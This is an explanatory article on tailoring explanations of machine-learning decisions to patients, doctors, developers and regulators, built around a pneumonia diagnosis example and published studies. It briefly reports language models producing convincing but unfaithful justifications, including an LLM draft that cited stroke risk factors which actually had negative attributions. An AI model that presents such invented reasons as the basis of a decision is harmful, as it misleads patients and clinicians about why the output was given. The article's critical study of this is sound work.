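# Explaining model decisions to different audiences: coarse, coarse-to-fine and fine-grained explanations

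## What granularity means and the three proposed levels

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It is needed because nobody writes these models' rules by hand. A neural network learns millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, from examples, and even the engineers who trained it cannot tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output.

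One medical case serves as the example throughout. A hospital gives a patient's chest X-ray, the radiologist's written report and a list of symptoms to a language model that can process images, which diagnoses pneumonia. The patient wants to know what the diagnosis is based on, in words she can follow. Her doctor, who has to decide on treatment, wants to know which findings led to the diagnosis so that he can compare them with his own reading. The developer who maintains the model wants to know what happened inside it, perhaps because it gave the same diagnosis for a healthy person last week.

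Researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee. These three explainees differ in their technical knowledge (how machine-learning models work) and their domain knowledge (the field the decision belongs to, here medicine). The developer has technical knowledge but probably knows little about medicine. The doctor has domain knowledge but often no technical knowledge, and the patient may have neither.

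### Basic terms

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all its inputs. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, adds an intermediate scope, the cohort, or subgroup of cases, such as all patients over seventy.

Many local explanations consist of attributions, which are numbers that measure how much one input, or a group of inputs, contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, first makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by masking random words in the radiology report. It then runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear equation to the results. Each word's coefficient in that equation is its attribution. SHAP, another common method, also assigns every input feature a signed contribution, which is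 positive if the feature pushed the model towards its output and negative if it pushed the model away from it.

A mechanistic explanation describes the computations inside the model. In its general form, the researcher looks for components φ₁ to φ_K, each with an identifiable job, and for a rule F that combines them, such that

f(x) ≈ F(φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …, φ_K(x)),

where f(x) is the model's output for the input x. In the pneumonia model, one φ might be a group of neurons that respond to pale patches in the lungs. Some writers use "mechanistic" and "global" as synonyms, but the words answer different questions. A developer who traces the computation behind a single diagnosis has an explanation that is both mechanistic and local.

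An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people or matches how they would reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. A model can output a wrong diagnosis with an accurate account of how it got there, or a convincing account that has little to do with the factors behind the diagnosis. Language models are prone to giving convincing but unfaithful accounts because, when a user asks one to justify its answer, it generates the justification by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

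*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts the risk of stroke. A language model drafted an explanation for a patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction. Both features actually had negative attributions, meaning they had pushed the output away from "stroke". Most readers would accept the draft's explanation anyway, since high blood pressure is a familiar risk factor for stroke.

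### The three levels

A survey of explainability in large language models, published in October 2025 and revised since, sorts explanations into three levels of granularity. Granularity means how finely an explanation divides what it explains, and how much of that it shows. The survey starts from the premise that one user may understand an explanation that another does not, depending on their technical knowledge and how they use it.

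In the survey, coarse explanations are meant for everyone and must contain no deep technical information. It lists general users and regulators as typical readers, though grouping regulators with lay readers is debatable. Its example is a video-capable language model's answer to a "Why?" question about a traffic scene. For the pneumonia patient, a coarse explanation might be that the system reported pneumonia because she has a fever and a cough and her X-ray shows a cloudy area in one lung.

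Coarse-to-fine explanations are for domain experts. They begin with an overview of the patterns, types of data or groups of features behind a decision, then reveal step by step the specific features, image regions or words that support it. The survey's example is community-acquired pneumonia, which people catch outside hospital. The overview attributes the output to a pneumonia-like pattern in the fever, cough and chest X-ray abnormalities. The next level of detail shows that the model's attention map highlights a 2 cm opacity, a whitish area, in the right lower lobe and the phrase "new infiltrate" in the radiology report. An attention map shows how heavily the model weighted each part of its input at some stage of the computation, but it may not faithfully explain the decision. The survey recommends this structure for doctors on the grounds that clinical reasoning also moves from first impressions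 to specific evidence.

Fine-grained explanations are for developers of language models and experts who need to debug or improve them. They are highly detailed and technical, down to individual weights and activations (the numbers that neurons produce for a given input). All mechanistic explanations belong to this level. The survey gives no more specific example, so the pneumonia example ends with the explanation for the doctor and has no version for developers.

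The idea of matching coarseness to the reader is older than language models of this kind. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to image classifiers, whose explanations are often heatmaps that colour the parts of a picture by their relevance to the output. They suggested giving ordinary users heatmaps that mark the relevant regions only roughly, after smoothing, filtering or contrast adjustment. They accepted that this discards information because it makes the picture easier to read. They thought developers may need all the information for every pixel, including the evidence against the output.

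The proposal gives developers this much detail so that they can find faults in a model. For example, one prize-winning image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many horse photographs, and neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition noticed for years. A heatmap exposes such a fault if it is precise enough to pick out the watermark.

Samek and Müller also sketched a medical version with different groups. A patient might learn that her blood sugar is too high, and a doctor that several blood values are related in an unusual way. A hospital or the US Food and Drug Administration might prefer patterns aggregated over many patients. This 2019 version differs from the 2025 scheme in two ways. It gives the doctor different and richer content than the patient, with no mention of an overview first. It also gives the regulator an explanation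 that covers many patients, whereas the 2025 scheme gives regulators the same coarse explanation as the general public.

### What the scheme rests on

The survey derives its levels from a review of published work and from demonstrations in medicine and driving. In one medical demonstration, ChatGPT (in October 2024) read a radiology report, diagnosed Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the bowel, and cited an abnormal stretch of the small intestine as evidence. In an example from a benchmark of medical errors, GPT-3.5 answered a clinical question incorrectly and justified its wrong answer. LIME, applied to a classifier that had found nothing abnormal in a medical note, gave its highest attribution to the word "no". The last example uses two networks in sequence. A selector picks words from a report, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone, which guarantees that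 the words shown to the doctor are the ones the prediction used.

For driving, the researchers took four scenes from a public video dataset and asked Video-LLaMA2, a language model that accepts video, causal questions, contrastive questions (why this and not that?) and counterfactual questions (what if something had been different?). The model answered correctly in three scenes. In the other, it first gave a wrong explanation and then failed on the contrastive follow-up.

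The researchers did not give patients, doctors or developers explanations at different levels, or measure what anyone understood. The demonstrations provide evidence about whether an explanation is correct or faithful, but little evidence about who can use it. The idea that each level suits a particular audience seems sensible, but it is still a hypothesis.

The revision adds no test of the three levels on explainees. It cites more recent work, some of it from 2026, including studies of interfaces that adapt explanations to the user. It also changes one of the four conditions for trusting a local explanation, which now requires correct answers to contrastive and counterfactual questions instead of contrastive and causal ones. The medical demonstrations and the four driving scenes are unchanged.

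### Five meanings of granularity

Even as a hypothesis, the scheme is hard to test as it stands, because "granularity" covers at least five properties of an explanation that can vary separately. Sokol and Flach list most of these properties separately in their checklist, although they too sometimes use "granularity" loosely.

In its plainest sense, granularity is the amount of detail. An explanation of the pneumonia output that lists three findings is less detailed than one that lists thirty. Sokol and Flach recommend parsimony, or filling the most gaps in the recipient's knowledge with the fewest arguments. However, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes that moderate granularity can help people understand AI. It cites an experiment in which a balance between coarse and fine explanations gave users a better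 mental model of a system's predictions.

An explanation can be too detailed to follow even if it contains no technical terms. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that classifies by a chain of simple tests such as "x₁ > 5". Anyone can check one such test, but a person can't follow a branch with fifty of them. The survey proposes generalising the reasoning at different levels "in linguistic terms", which both reduces the detail and changes the vocabulary.

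Granularity can also refer to the size of the units into which an explanation divides its object. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels, and a method could in principle assign an attribution to each. LIME instead groups neighbouring pixels into patches called super-pixels and scores the patches. Unit size is separate from the amount of detail, though the two are easy to confuse because explanations with larger units are usually shorter. A heatmap that scores all forty patches of an image covers the whole image in large units, while a list of the five most important pixels uses tiny units but omits nearly all of the image.

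Explanations also differ in vocabulary, but no single scale from plain to technical can rank the doctor's text against the developer's, because the two audiences know different terms. Sokol and Flach therefore separate audiences with machine-learning knowledge from audiences with domain knowledge. In the pneumonia example, "opacity in the right lower lobe" is everyday language for a lung specialist but technical for the patient and perhaps for the developer. "Attention map" is technical for the doctor, even though it appears in the explanation intended for doctors.

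Plainer wording can also keep all the detail. "A cloudy patch about two centimetres wide in the lower part of your right lung" has the same content as the medical phrase.

A deeper difference is that the doctor's explanation describes a feature of the image, the 2 cm opacity, while the developer's describes activations, which are numbers inside the network. Adding detail about the opacity's edges, density or exact position never produces a statement about activations. Calling one explanation finer than the other hides this difference.

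Conversely, an explanation of a model's internals can be coarse. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method for finding which visual concepts make a neuron respond. For one neuron in a network that classifies birds, the method gives two descriptions, one in terms of whole birds (shapes, colours, species) and another in terms of parts of birds. The paper calls these two granularities. Both describe the same neuron, but the whole-bird description uses large, familiar units.

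Explanations also differ in how narrow a question they answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) calls this "semantic granularity". If a classifier labels a picture "husky", one explanation may point to general dog features, and a narrower one to the fur pattern or blue eyes that separate huskies from other dogs. The pneumonia doctor can likewise ask why the model found a lung infection at all, or why it output pneumonia rather than bronchitis. A finding such as the fever may answer the broad question without helping to answer the narrow one.

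The remaining property is order of presentation. Progressive disclosure means showing a summary first and further detail later or on request. Suppose two documents contain the same sentences about the patient's X-ray, but the first opens with the overview and the second ends with it. They have the same detail, units, vocabulary and object, but only the first is a coarse-to-fine explanation. The 2024 survey of user studies therefore discusses progressive disclosure separately from its finding on moderate granularity.

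The table sets the three levels against the five properties, using only what the scheme's definitions and examples specify.

| | Coarse | Coarse-to-fine | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | not specified, apparently little | little at first, then more | a great deal |
| Size of units | not specified | groups of features, then single features, regions or words | single weights and activations |
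| Vocabulary | no deep technical terms | not specified; the example mixes medical and machine-learning terms | technical |
| What is explained | a single output, in the example | a single output, through evidence in the input | the model's inner workings |
| Order | not specified | overview first, then evidence | not specified |

### A level of a different kind

The coarse-to-fine level is defined by the order in which it presents information, while the other two are defined by their content. A coarse explanation leaves out technical matter, and a fine-grained one includes the model's internals. The three levels therefore do not form a single scale of detail with the doctor in the middle. A doctor who reads the whole pneumonia explanation sees more detail than the patient but learns no more about the model's weights. "Fine" refers to specific evidence from the patient's record in "coarse-to-fine"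 and to the parts of a neural network in "fine-grained".

The definitions also allow the levels to overlap. A developer could receive an overview of the groups of neurons involved in the diagnosis, then the individual neurons, then their weights. That explanation would be fine-grained in content and coarse-to-fine in order. A patient could likewise start with one plain sentence and open more if she wished, all without technical terms. Only the argument from clinical reasoning connects the overview-first order with doctors in particular.

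An experiment on the scheme would have the same problem. Suppose doctors did better with the coarse-to-fine pneumonia explanation than with a fine-grained one. The two explanations differ in order, vocabulary, unit size and what they explain, so a researcher could not tell which difference had helped. To test whether order matters, the researcher would have to hold the other three constant.

Musicco and colleagues built a system that comes close to this kind of control. For each case, it stores the prediction, the SHAP attributions, the meaning of each feature and a set of restrictions (no claims about causes, no treatment advice) in a fixed record that limits what the explanations may assert. The system uses this record to produce separate texts for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist. One language-model component plans each text's order, level of detail, tone, terminology and necessary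 cautions. Another writes the text, and a third checks the draft against the record and can send it back up to twice. All three readers get explanations based on the same evidence, whereas the three-level scheme gives developers a different kind of evidence.

Musicco and colleagues tested the system on predictions of diabetes and stroke, using language models as judges and surveying target readers. Independent judges consistently matched the texts to their intended audiences, and the versions for patients and clinicians ranked above all eleven alternatives. For data scientists, simpler systems that used a single audience-specific prompt did better. A preferred explanation is not necessarily better understood, but the results show that a writer can produce recognisably different explanations for different people without changing the underlying evidence.

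Changing the order, wording and detail of an explanation may be enough for the patient and the doctor, but the developer sometimes needs different evidence. SHAP attributions relate inputs to outputs, so rewording them cannot show the developer which neurons produced last week's false diagnosis.

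## Finding out what the explainee knows and needs

Before explaining the pneumonia diagnosis, a writer has to find out how much technical knowledge and domain knowledge the reader has, and what they will do with the explanation. The two kinds of knowledge need separate ratings because a reader's level of one is a poor guide to their level of the other. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates both for four groups of people and gives each group a goal.

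| Group | Domain knowledge | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | low | high | analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Operators, such as doctors and bankers | high | low | use the output to support a decision |
| Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers | medium | medium | assess fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects, such as patients and customers | low | low | understand, contest or come to trust a decision that affects them |

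The ratings describe typical members of each group, and no group is rated high on both technical and domain knowledge. Dhar and colleagues warn against relying on job titles and note that one person can hold several roles, as when a developer audits a model. The table works best as a first guess, which the writer then corrects by asking the reader.

### Kinds of knowledge and reasons for wanting an explanation

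Many earlier schemes sorted people into experts and novices, or by role, and inferred their needs from the category. They treated debugging, for example, as a task for experts. But a nurse who doesn't know how the pneumonia model works may be the first to notice that it gives false alarms for patients who were lying down during the X-ray.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. They distinguish formal knowledge, which comes from textbooks and long education, from instrumental knowledge, which comes from practice with tools. Personal knowledge consists of a person's own experiences, memories and values, and is hard to write down. People can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the domain of the data, and the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which they meet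 the system. Applied to the pneumonia model, the combinations look like this:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | the mathematics of training a network | experience with standard software and ready-made models | an engineer's own tricks for getting a model to work |
| Medicine | the theory of lung infection and its treatment | practice in reading X-rays | memories of having had pneumonia |
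| Milieu | research on unequal access to health care | everyday use of chatbots and other automated systems | past treatment at this hospital, and attitudes to it |

The needs form a hierarchy. At the top are understanding the model and trusting it, two long-term goals that no single explanation can achieve. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with standards or regulations
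- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying an action that the output influenced
- finding out how one's own data is used
- learning about the domain
- contesting a decision

The bottom level consists of five tasks that a reader can carry out with an explanation: judging whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, learning the model's strengths and limits, finding out what information the model uses, and finding out how different factors influence its output.

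The same task can serve different objectives. The doctor judges how reliable the pneumonia output is to decide on antibiotics, while the patient may do so to dispute the diagnosis. Both need evidence about reliability, but in different words. The writer can therefore choose an explanation's content based on the reader's task and its wording based on the reader's knowledge. In the three-level scheme, by contrast, the audience determines both.

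To test their categories, Suresh and colleagues applied them to 58 papers on interpretable machine learning. Every combination of knowledge and context appeared in more than one paper, but the counts varied widely. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers, and formal knowledge of the milieu in only four. Debugging appeared in 21 papers, as did justifying an action, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and finding out how one's data is used in six.

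The exercise shows that the categories can describe existing research, but not that explanations based on them are easier to understand. Nine combinations of knowledge and 14 goals, objectives and tasks are too many to go through with a sick patient. A writer could get most of this information by asking what the reader already knows about the illness, whether they have used or built a system like this one, what they have to decide, and how much time they have.

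### Two readers whom a single scale misplaces

Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia case is a radiologist who also programs. She is at the top of a scale from novice to expert, but the explanation she needs also depends on her task. While she is treating the patient, she needs the findings behind the diagnosis, and a list of activations would only slow her down. If she later wants to report a fault to the manufacturer, she might want attributions for the image, or the results of running the model again with the suspicious region masked.

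She may also have less technical knowledge than her programming suggests, since someone who writes scripts to sort scans may never have trained a neural network. But clinical experience can partly make up for a lack of technical knowledge. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI but already expected its output to be imperfect because they had worked with other clinical technologies. Some could also think of cases to test it on.

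The second reader is a patient who works as a statistician. A scheme based on roles would class him as a layperson, and one based on technical knowledge might class him with the developers. Averaging his two ratings would put him in the middle, and he would probably get a text that explains what a probability is but leaves "infiltrate" undefined. He needs the medical terms in everyday language, but he can understand error rates, uncertainty ranges and the linear equation that LIME fits. He still has a patient's decisions to make, such as whether to accept the treatment or ask for a second opinion, and an account of the model's neurons would not help him make them, however well he followed the mathematics.

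### Whether technical knowledge decides what people understand

The three-level scheme is based on the assumption that technical knowledge largely determines which explanations a person can understand. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without an AI background. The first group was 96 students on a university AI course who had already taken exams on the learning method used in the experiment. The second was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. A test confirmed the difference in knowledge, and the groups did not differ significantly in age or education level.

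Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain language, another announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third gave unlabelled numbers, which were estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing participants were to give them a second chance.

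The robot that gave reasons came first overall, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked it. But across all five rankings, people without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. On understandability alone, the students' odds for the numerical robot were almost nine times the other group's.

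Technical knowledge therefore affected what people found understandable. But even the students found the plain announcements easier to understand than the numbers, and only a small minority worked out what the numbers meant.

Both groups also trusted the numbers too much. The students rated the numerical robot as more intelligent than the announcing one, and many thought they could use its numbers to debug it. The numbers show which move the robot rates highest, but not why. Some people without an AI background thought better of the robot because it confused them. One of them "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output was incomprehensible.

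The study's rankings record impressions rather than comprehension, since participants didn't have to answer questions about the robots' behaviour or act on the explanations. Unlabelled numbers are also an unusually poor technical explanation, and labels might have helped the students more than the online workers. Still, the result is a warning that developers may feel well informed by a screen full of activations without learning anything about the fault they are investigating.

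### What domain expertise changes

Similarly, we might expect domain experts to notice when a model is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise credits the student's effort and is more specific than "good job". After a short training module, all participants judged some examples alone and others with advice from GPT-4. The advice came either with no explanation or with a written reason, highlighted words or both. The researchers selected the examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

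Over-reliance means making an error by following wrong advice, and under-reliance means making an error by rejecting correct advice. The table gives the error rates without advice and the average error rates across the four versions with advice.

| | Tutors, no advice | Tutors, with advice | Non-tutors, no advice | Non-tutors, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
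| Errors where the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |

Non-tutors followed the AI more, so they gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues describe this as over-reliance by novices and under-reliance by experts. The over-reliance looks less extreme next to the columns without advice, where both groups missed about half of the examples that the AI got wrong.

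It is also doubtful that the tutors were experts at this task. Without advice, they judged 70% of the examples correctly and the non-tutors 71%, which is not a significant difference. The tutors' average age was 22, against 39 for the non-tutors, so age may explain some of the gap in reliance. The study did not measure technical knowledge. It suggests that, for profiling, a job title is weak evidence of skill at a particular judgement, and a person's record on similar cases would be better.

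Written reasons made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect on reliance. When the advice came with a written reason alone, tutors and non-tutors no longer differed significantly in either kind of error. Neither form significantly improved accuracy.

Experience within a profession may also matter. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. A senior nurse said that junior staff, who are still learning, need explanations more than senior staff. The paper's discussion builds on this idea, but only two of the 14 participants mentioned that experience affects the need for explanations. Just three of the 14 had less than ten years' experience, so the evidence mostly reflects senior staff's views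 of their junior colleagues.

Six participants said that the need for explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. One nurse thought that a suggestion about which bed to use might need less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which a clinician could confuse with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. This supports asking about the decision as well as the person. The same senior doctor might want no explanation for a routine case and a detailed one for an ambiguous X-ray.

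### Regulators

The three-level scheme groups regulators with lay readers, but some regulators have described quite different needs. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops convened by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, where regulators, clinicians and data scientists discussed what each needed. The group examined three models that predict heart attack risk from synthetic patient records: a logistic regression, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a neural network.

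The regulators mainly wanted global explanations. They found rankings of the most influential features useful, partly because the rankings differed between models. Age came first in the random forest, while a history of angina or heart attack came first in the other two models. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one and check with clinicians that the leading features make medical sense. They thought a simpler model might be more suitable if it performed about as well as a complex one.

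The regulators also wanted to know where a model fails. The documentation should name the subgroups of patients for whom the model performs badly and describe the situations in which it does not work as intended. The regulators showed no strong interest in why a model had classified a particular patient as high-risk.

The regulators' interest in local explanations was mostly about how clinicians would use them. In a small pilot study, eight other clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients before and after seeing the neural network's output and explanations. They disagreed with the model six times and changed their diagnosis to match it in five of those cases. Overall accuracy improved, but the clinicians also adopted the model's wrong diagnosis for a high-risk patient. The regulators saw this as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

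A regulator reviewing the pneumonia model would therefore learn little from a sentence about one patient's fever and cloudy X-ray. A document listing the model's error rates for different age groups and hospitals, its most influential features and its known failures would be more useful. This document doesn't fit any of the three levels, because it covers far more cases than the coarse explanation but doesn't have to describe individual weights. Samek and Müller's 2019 proposal, which gave regulators patterns from many patients, came closer to what the workshops found.

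The group received a short tutorial on machine learning before interpreting the results, so plain definitions are still useful in an explanation for regulators. Dhar and colleagues likewise rate auditors' technical knowledge as medium, and suggest that auditors may need evidence about a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

The workshops are limited evidence about regulators in general, because only five of the group's 18 listed members came from the agency, and two of those five co-wrote the paper. An official investigating a complaint about one patient might well need a local explanation, so the writer has to ask regulators about their task too.

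### Letting a language model tailor the explanation

A hospital can't interview every reader, but language models can rewrite an explanation for a given profile in seconds. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for machine-learning engineers, domain experts and non-technical users. For each prediction, the system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor (which produces short rules) and uses numerical criteria to select one of the results. A language model then combines that result with passages from relevant documents and writes a text for the chosen profile. Readers can ask follow-up questions in a chat.

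The system's average satisfaction score was at least 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every combination of profile and method. But a language model simulated the ratings, and no engineers, doctors or patients read the texts.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by 14 language models with those of 216 people for explanations of film recommendations. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to people, but their scores agreed poorly with people's. Neither the models nor the people reliably noticed false statements. A simulated score of 3.8 is therefore weak evidence of the score real doctors would give, and a high score does not show that an explanation is accurate.

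Their explanations came from 18 versions of a prompt. The versions differed in whether they described the user as a layperson or as someone who understands recommender systems, and in whether they included the user's viewing history, information about the system and the goal of the explanation. A prompt for an expert often contains more information as well as a different description of the user, so unless these are varied separately, it is hard to tell which one changed the text.

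Another test is whether people can tell who an explanation was written for. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) built a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It estimates a user's attention and understanding, then chooses a level of detail, tone and format. Five computer scientists read 72 of its explanations and guessed whether each was for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

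Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, with 37% identified correctly in construction and 23% in farming. The study design may be partly responsible, because it combined every profile with every level of detail, tone and format, so some texts for AI experts were short and casual. Even so, a writer can't assume that putting "for a non-expert" in a prompt will produce an explanation recognisably written for one.

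Profiles also go out of date. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) collected 1,270 questions that 40 students asked a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise for each question on five levels. Their ratings varied with the subtopic, and some changed during a session as the students became more familiar with the material or met something unexpected, so one fixed label per person would have missed these differences.

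Their system estimates expertise from the wording of a question and the rhythm of the typing. Its estimates were off by 0.40 of a level on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. That earlier method is a weak baseline, since about half of the questions had the lowest rating and labelling every question "novice" would have given an average error of about 0.95. A version of the system without the typing data had an error of 0.49, so most of the accuracy came from the wording.

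In a follow-up with 16 of the students, average satisfaction was 3.59 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers that used the system's estimate and 4.01 for answers that used the student's own rating. The last two did not differ significantly. If a system can ask readers how much they know, it may gain little by monitoring their typing. But the study measured satisfaction rather than understanding, and people can misjudge their own expertise.

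### Signs of a wrong profile

The easiest mistake to notice is using the wrong level of vocabulary. If the doctor asks what an attention map is, the writer has overestimated her technical knowledge and should explain the term without simplifying the medicine. Another sign of a misjudged explanation is that the reader takes too long or gives up. In the UK workshops, clinicians found LIME's charts hard to interpret and too slow for clinical work, although the data scientists had thought them simple.

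When a reader asks a question that the explanation doesn't address, it suggests that the writer has misjudged the task. Suppose the doctor reads the three findings behind the pneumonia diagnosis and then asks how often the model misses the disease in elderly patients. She has understood the text, but she needs to know the model's limits, and more detail about the same findings won't provide that.

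Automatic profiling can also fail less visibly. One student who claimed expert knowledge asked Park and colleagues' chatbot for everything about two scheduling methods used in computing. A version that used only the wording classed the student as a novice because the request was so broad. A chemistry beginner typed a question about spectroscopy fluently, and a version that used only the typing classed that student as proficient. The first student would probably have received an answer full of things they already knew, and the second an answer that was too advanced.

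The mistake is hardest to detect when the reader is pleased with the explanation. Ehsan and colleagues' participants admired numbers they could not interpret, so satisfaction alone would not have revealed the problem. The writer can ask the reader to restate the explanation in their own words, or to say what they would do differently because of it. A patient who can only repeat that the model was "97% sure" needs a different explanation, even if she says the first one was clear.

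## Writing a coarse explanation for people without technical knowledge

The writer of a coarse explanation chooses the question to answer, selects the few reasons that most influenced the decision, describes them in ordinary words, states how uncertain the result is, and tells the reader what they can do next. Choosing the question and the reasons matters most, because mistakes there are hard to spot in the finished text.

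### From the question to the text

The pneumonia patient may want to know why the model predicted pneumonia, why it predicted pneumonia rather than a bad cold, or what would have changed the result. These questions need different answers. For example, her fever helps explain why the model predicted an illness at all, but it does little to explain why the model predicted pneumonia rather than a bad cold, because people with bad colds have fevers too.

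A counterfactual explanation suits someone who was denied a loan and wants to know how to get approved, an example from *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The patient can't choose to stop having a fever, but a counterfactual could still help her catch an error, because she is the person most likely to notice if the result depends on a symptom she never had.

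The reasons have to come from measurements of the model, not from a justification that the model writes for itself. SHAP attributions are convenient here because they add up. The model's output equals a baseline, which is its typical output, plus the attributions of all the inputs:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M.

Suppose the model's pneumonia score is 0.90 for this patient and its baseline is 0.20. The attributions must then add up to 0.70, and might look like this (the numbers are invented):

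| Finding | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the right lung | +0.38 |
| Fever | +0.17 |
| Cough | +0.09 |
| Thirty other findings together | +0.10 |
| No shortness of breath | −0.04 |

The first three findings contribute 0.64, so the writer can leave out the thirty small ones without misleading the patient. If the small findings had together contributed 0.45, naming only the cloudy area, fever and cough would mislead the patient. The writer would then have to say that many small signs together contributed substantially.

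Grouping carries a similar risk. If the patient's age raises the score by 0.20 and her medical history lowers it by 0.20, a combined group called "background" has an attribution of zero, and the patient would not learn that either of them mattered.

Naming the reasons for a prediction means translating both the feature names and their numbers. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts a household's electricity use for the coming week. The model's SHAP output is "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08". In everyday words, last week's high use pushes the forecast up, the time of year pushes it down, and a coming holiday raises it slightly.

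A language model can do this translation, but it can also write a convincing explanation without any attributions to translate. Lukassen and colleagues had three language models write 660 explanations of such forecasts. Some prompts included SHAP or LIME attributions, while others gave only the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's accuracy. Two language models scored the texts from 1 to 5. Texts written without attributions scored 4.31 for how well a lay reader would understand them, compared with 4.31 for those written with LIME and 4.32 for those written with SHAP. Attributions made a small difference only to the score for expert readers.

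No people rated these texts, and much about electricity use can be explained from common knowledge. But pneumonia is also familiar enough for a language model to guess the usual reasons. A text that reads well to a patient therefore doesn't show whether its writer had any information about why the model being explained made its decision.

A coarse explanation should also tell the patient how often the model is wrong. A pneumonia score of 0.90 may not mean that the model is right in 90% of such cases, so somebody has to check its scores against the final diagnoses of past patients. The explanation should give the result of that check, preferably as a number of people. If nobody has done the check, the explanation should say that the hospital doesn't know how often the model is wrong.

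### A good and a bad explanation of the same diagnosis

With the attributions above, the hospital could give the patient this text:

> A computer program checked your chest X-ray, the X-ray specialist's report and the symptoms you told us about, and reported pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. The main reason was a cloudy patch in the lower part of your right lung. Without it, the program would not have reported pneumonia. Your fever and cough also counted towards this result, while not being short of breath counted slightly against it. The program is sometimes wrong, and about 1 in every 10 people who get this result has something else. Your doctor will also look at the X-ray before deciding on treatment with you. You can tell your doctor if we have any of your symptoms wrong, ask what else could cause the cloudy patch, or ask for a second opinion.

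The error rate is invented, and a real hospital would take it from its own records. To support the sentence about what would happen without the cloudy patch, somebody has to mask the patch in the X-ray, delete the words "new infiltrate" from the report and run the model again. Subtracting 0.38 from 0.90 does not give the score without the patch, because a SHAP attribution is an average over many combinations of inputs.

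A worse explanation might look like this:

> Our AI analysed thousands of features and diagnosed pneumonia with 97% confidence. Its attention map strongly highlighted an infiltrate in the right lower lobe. Pneumonia typically causes fever, cough and shortness of breath, so the diagnosis fits your case well. You don't need to do anything.

The obvious fault is the vocabulary, since the patient probably doesn't know what an attention map or an infiltrate is. The third sentence has a more serious fault. It describes the disease instead of the model's decision, and it suggests that shortness of breath supported the diagnosis. The patient isn't short of breath, and that lowered the score. A language model made the same kind of mistake with hypertension in the stroke example.

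The 97% is presumably the model's own score, but the patient will read it as the chance that she has pneumonia. "Thousands of features" may be true, but she learns nothing from it except that the system is impressive, as with the unlabelled numbers in Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment. The last sentence discourages her from checking her recorded symptoms, the one part of the input she knows better than anyone else.

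### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation and sets limits on its form. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) gives guidance on those limits. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed to her even suggested that her credit was good.

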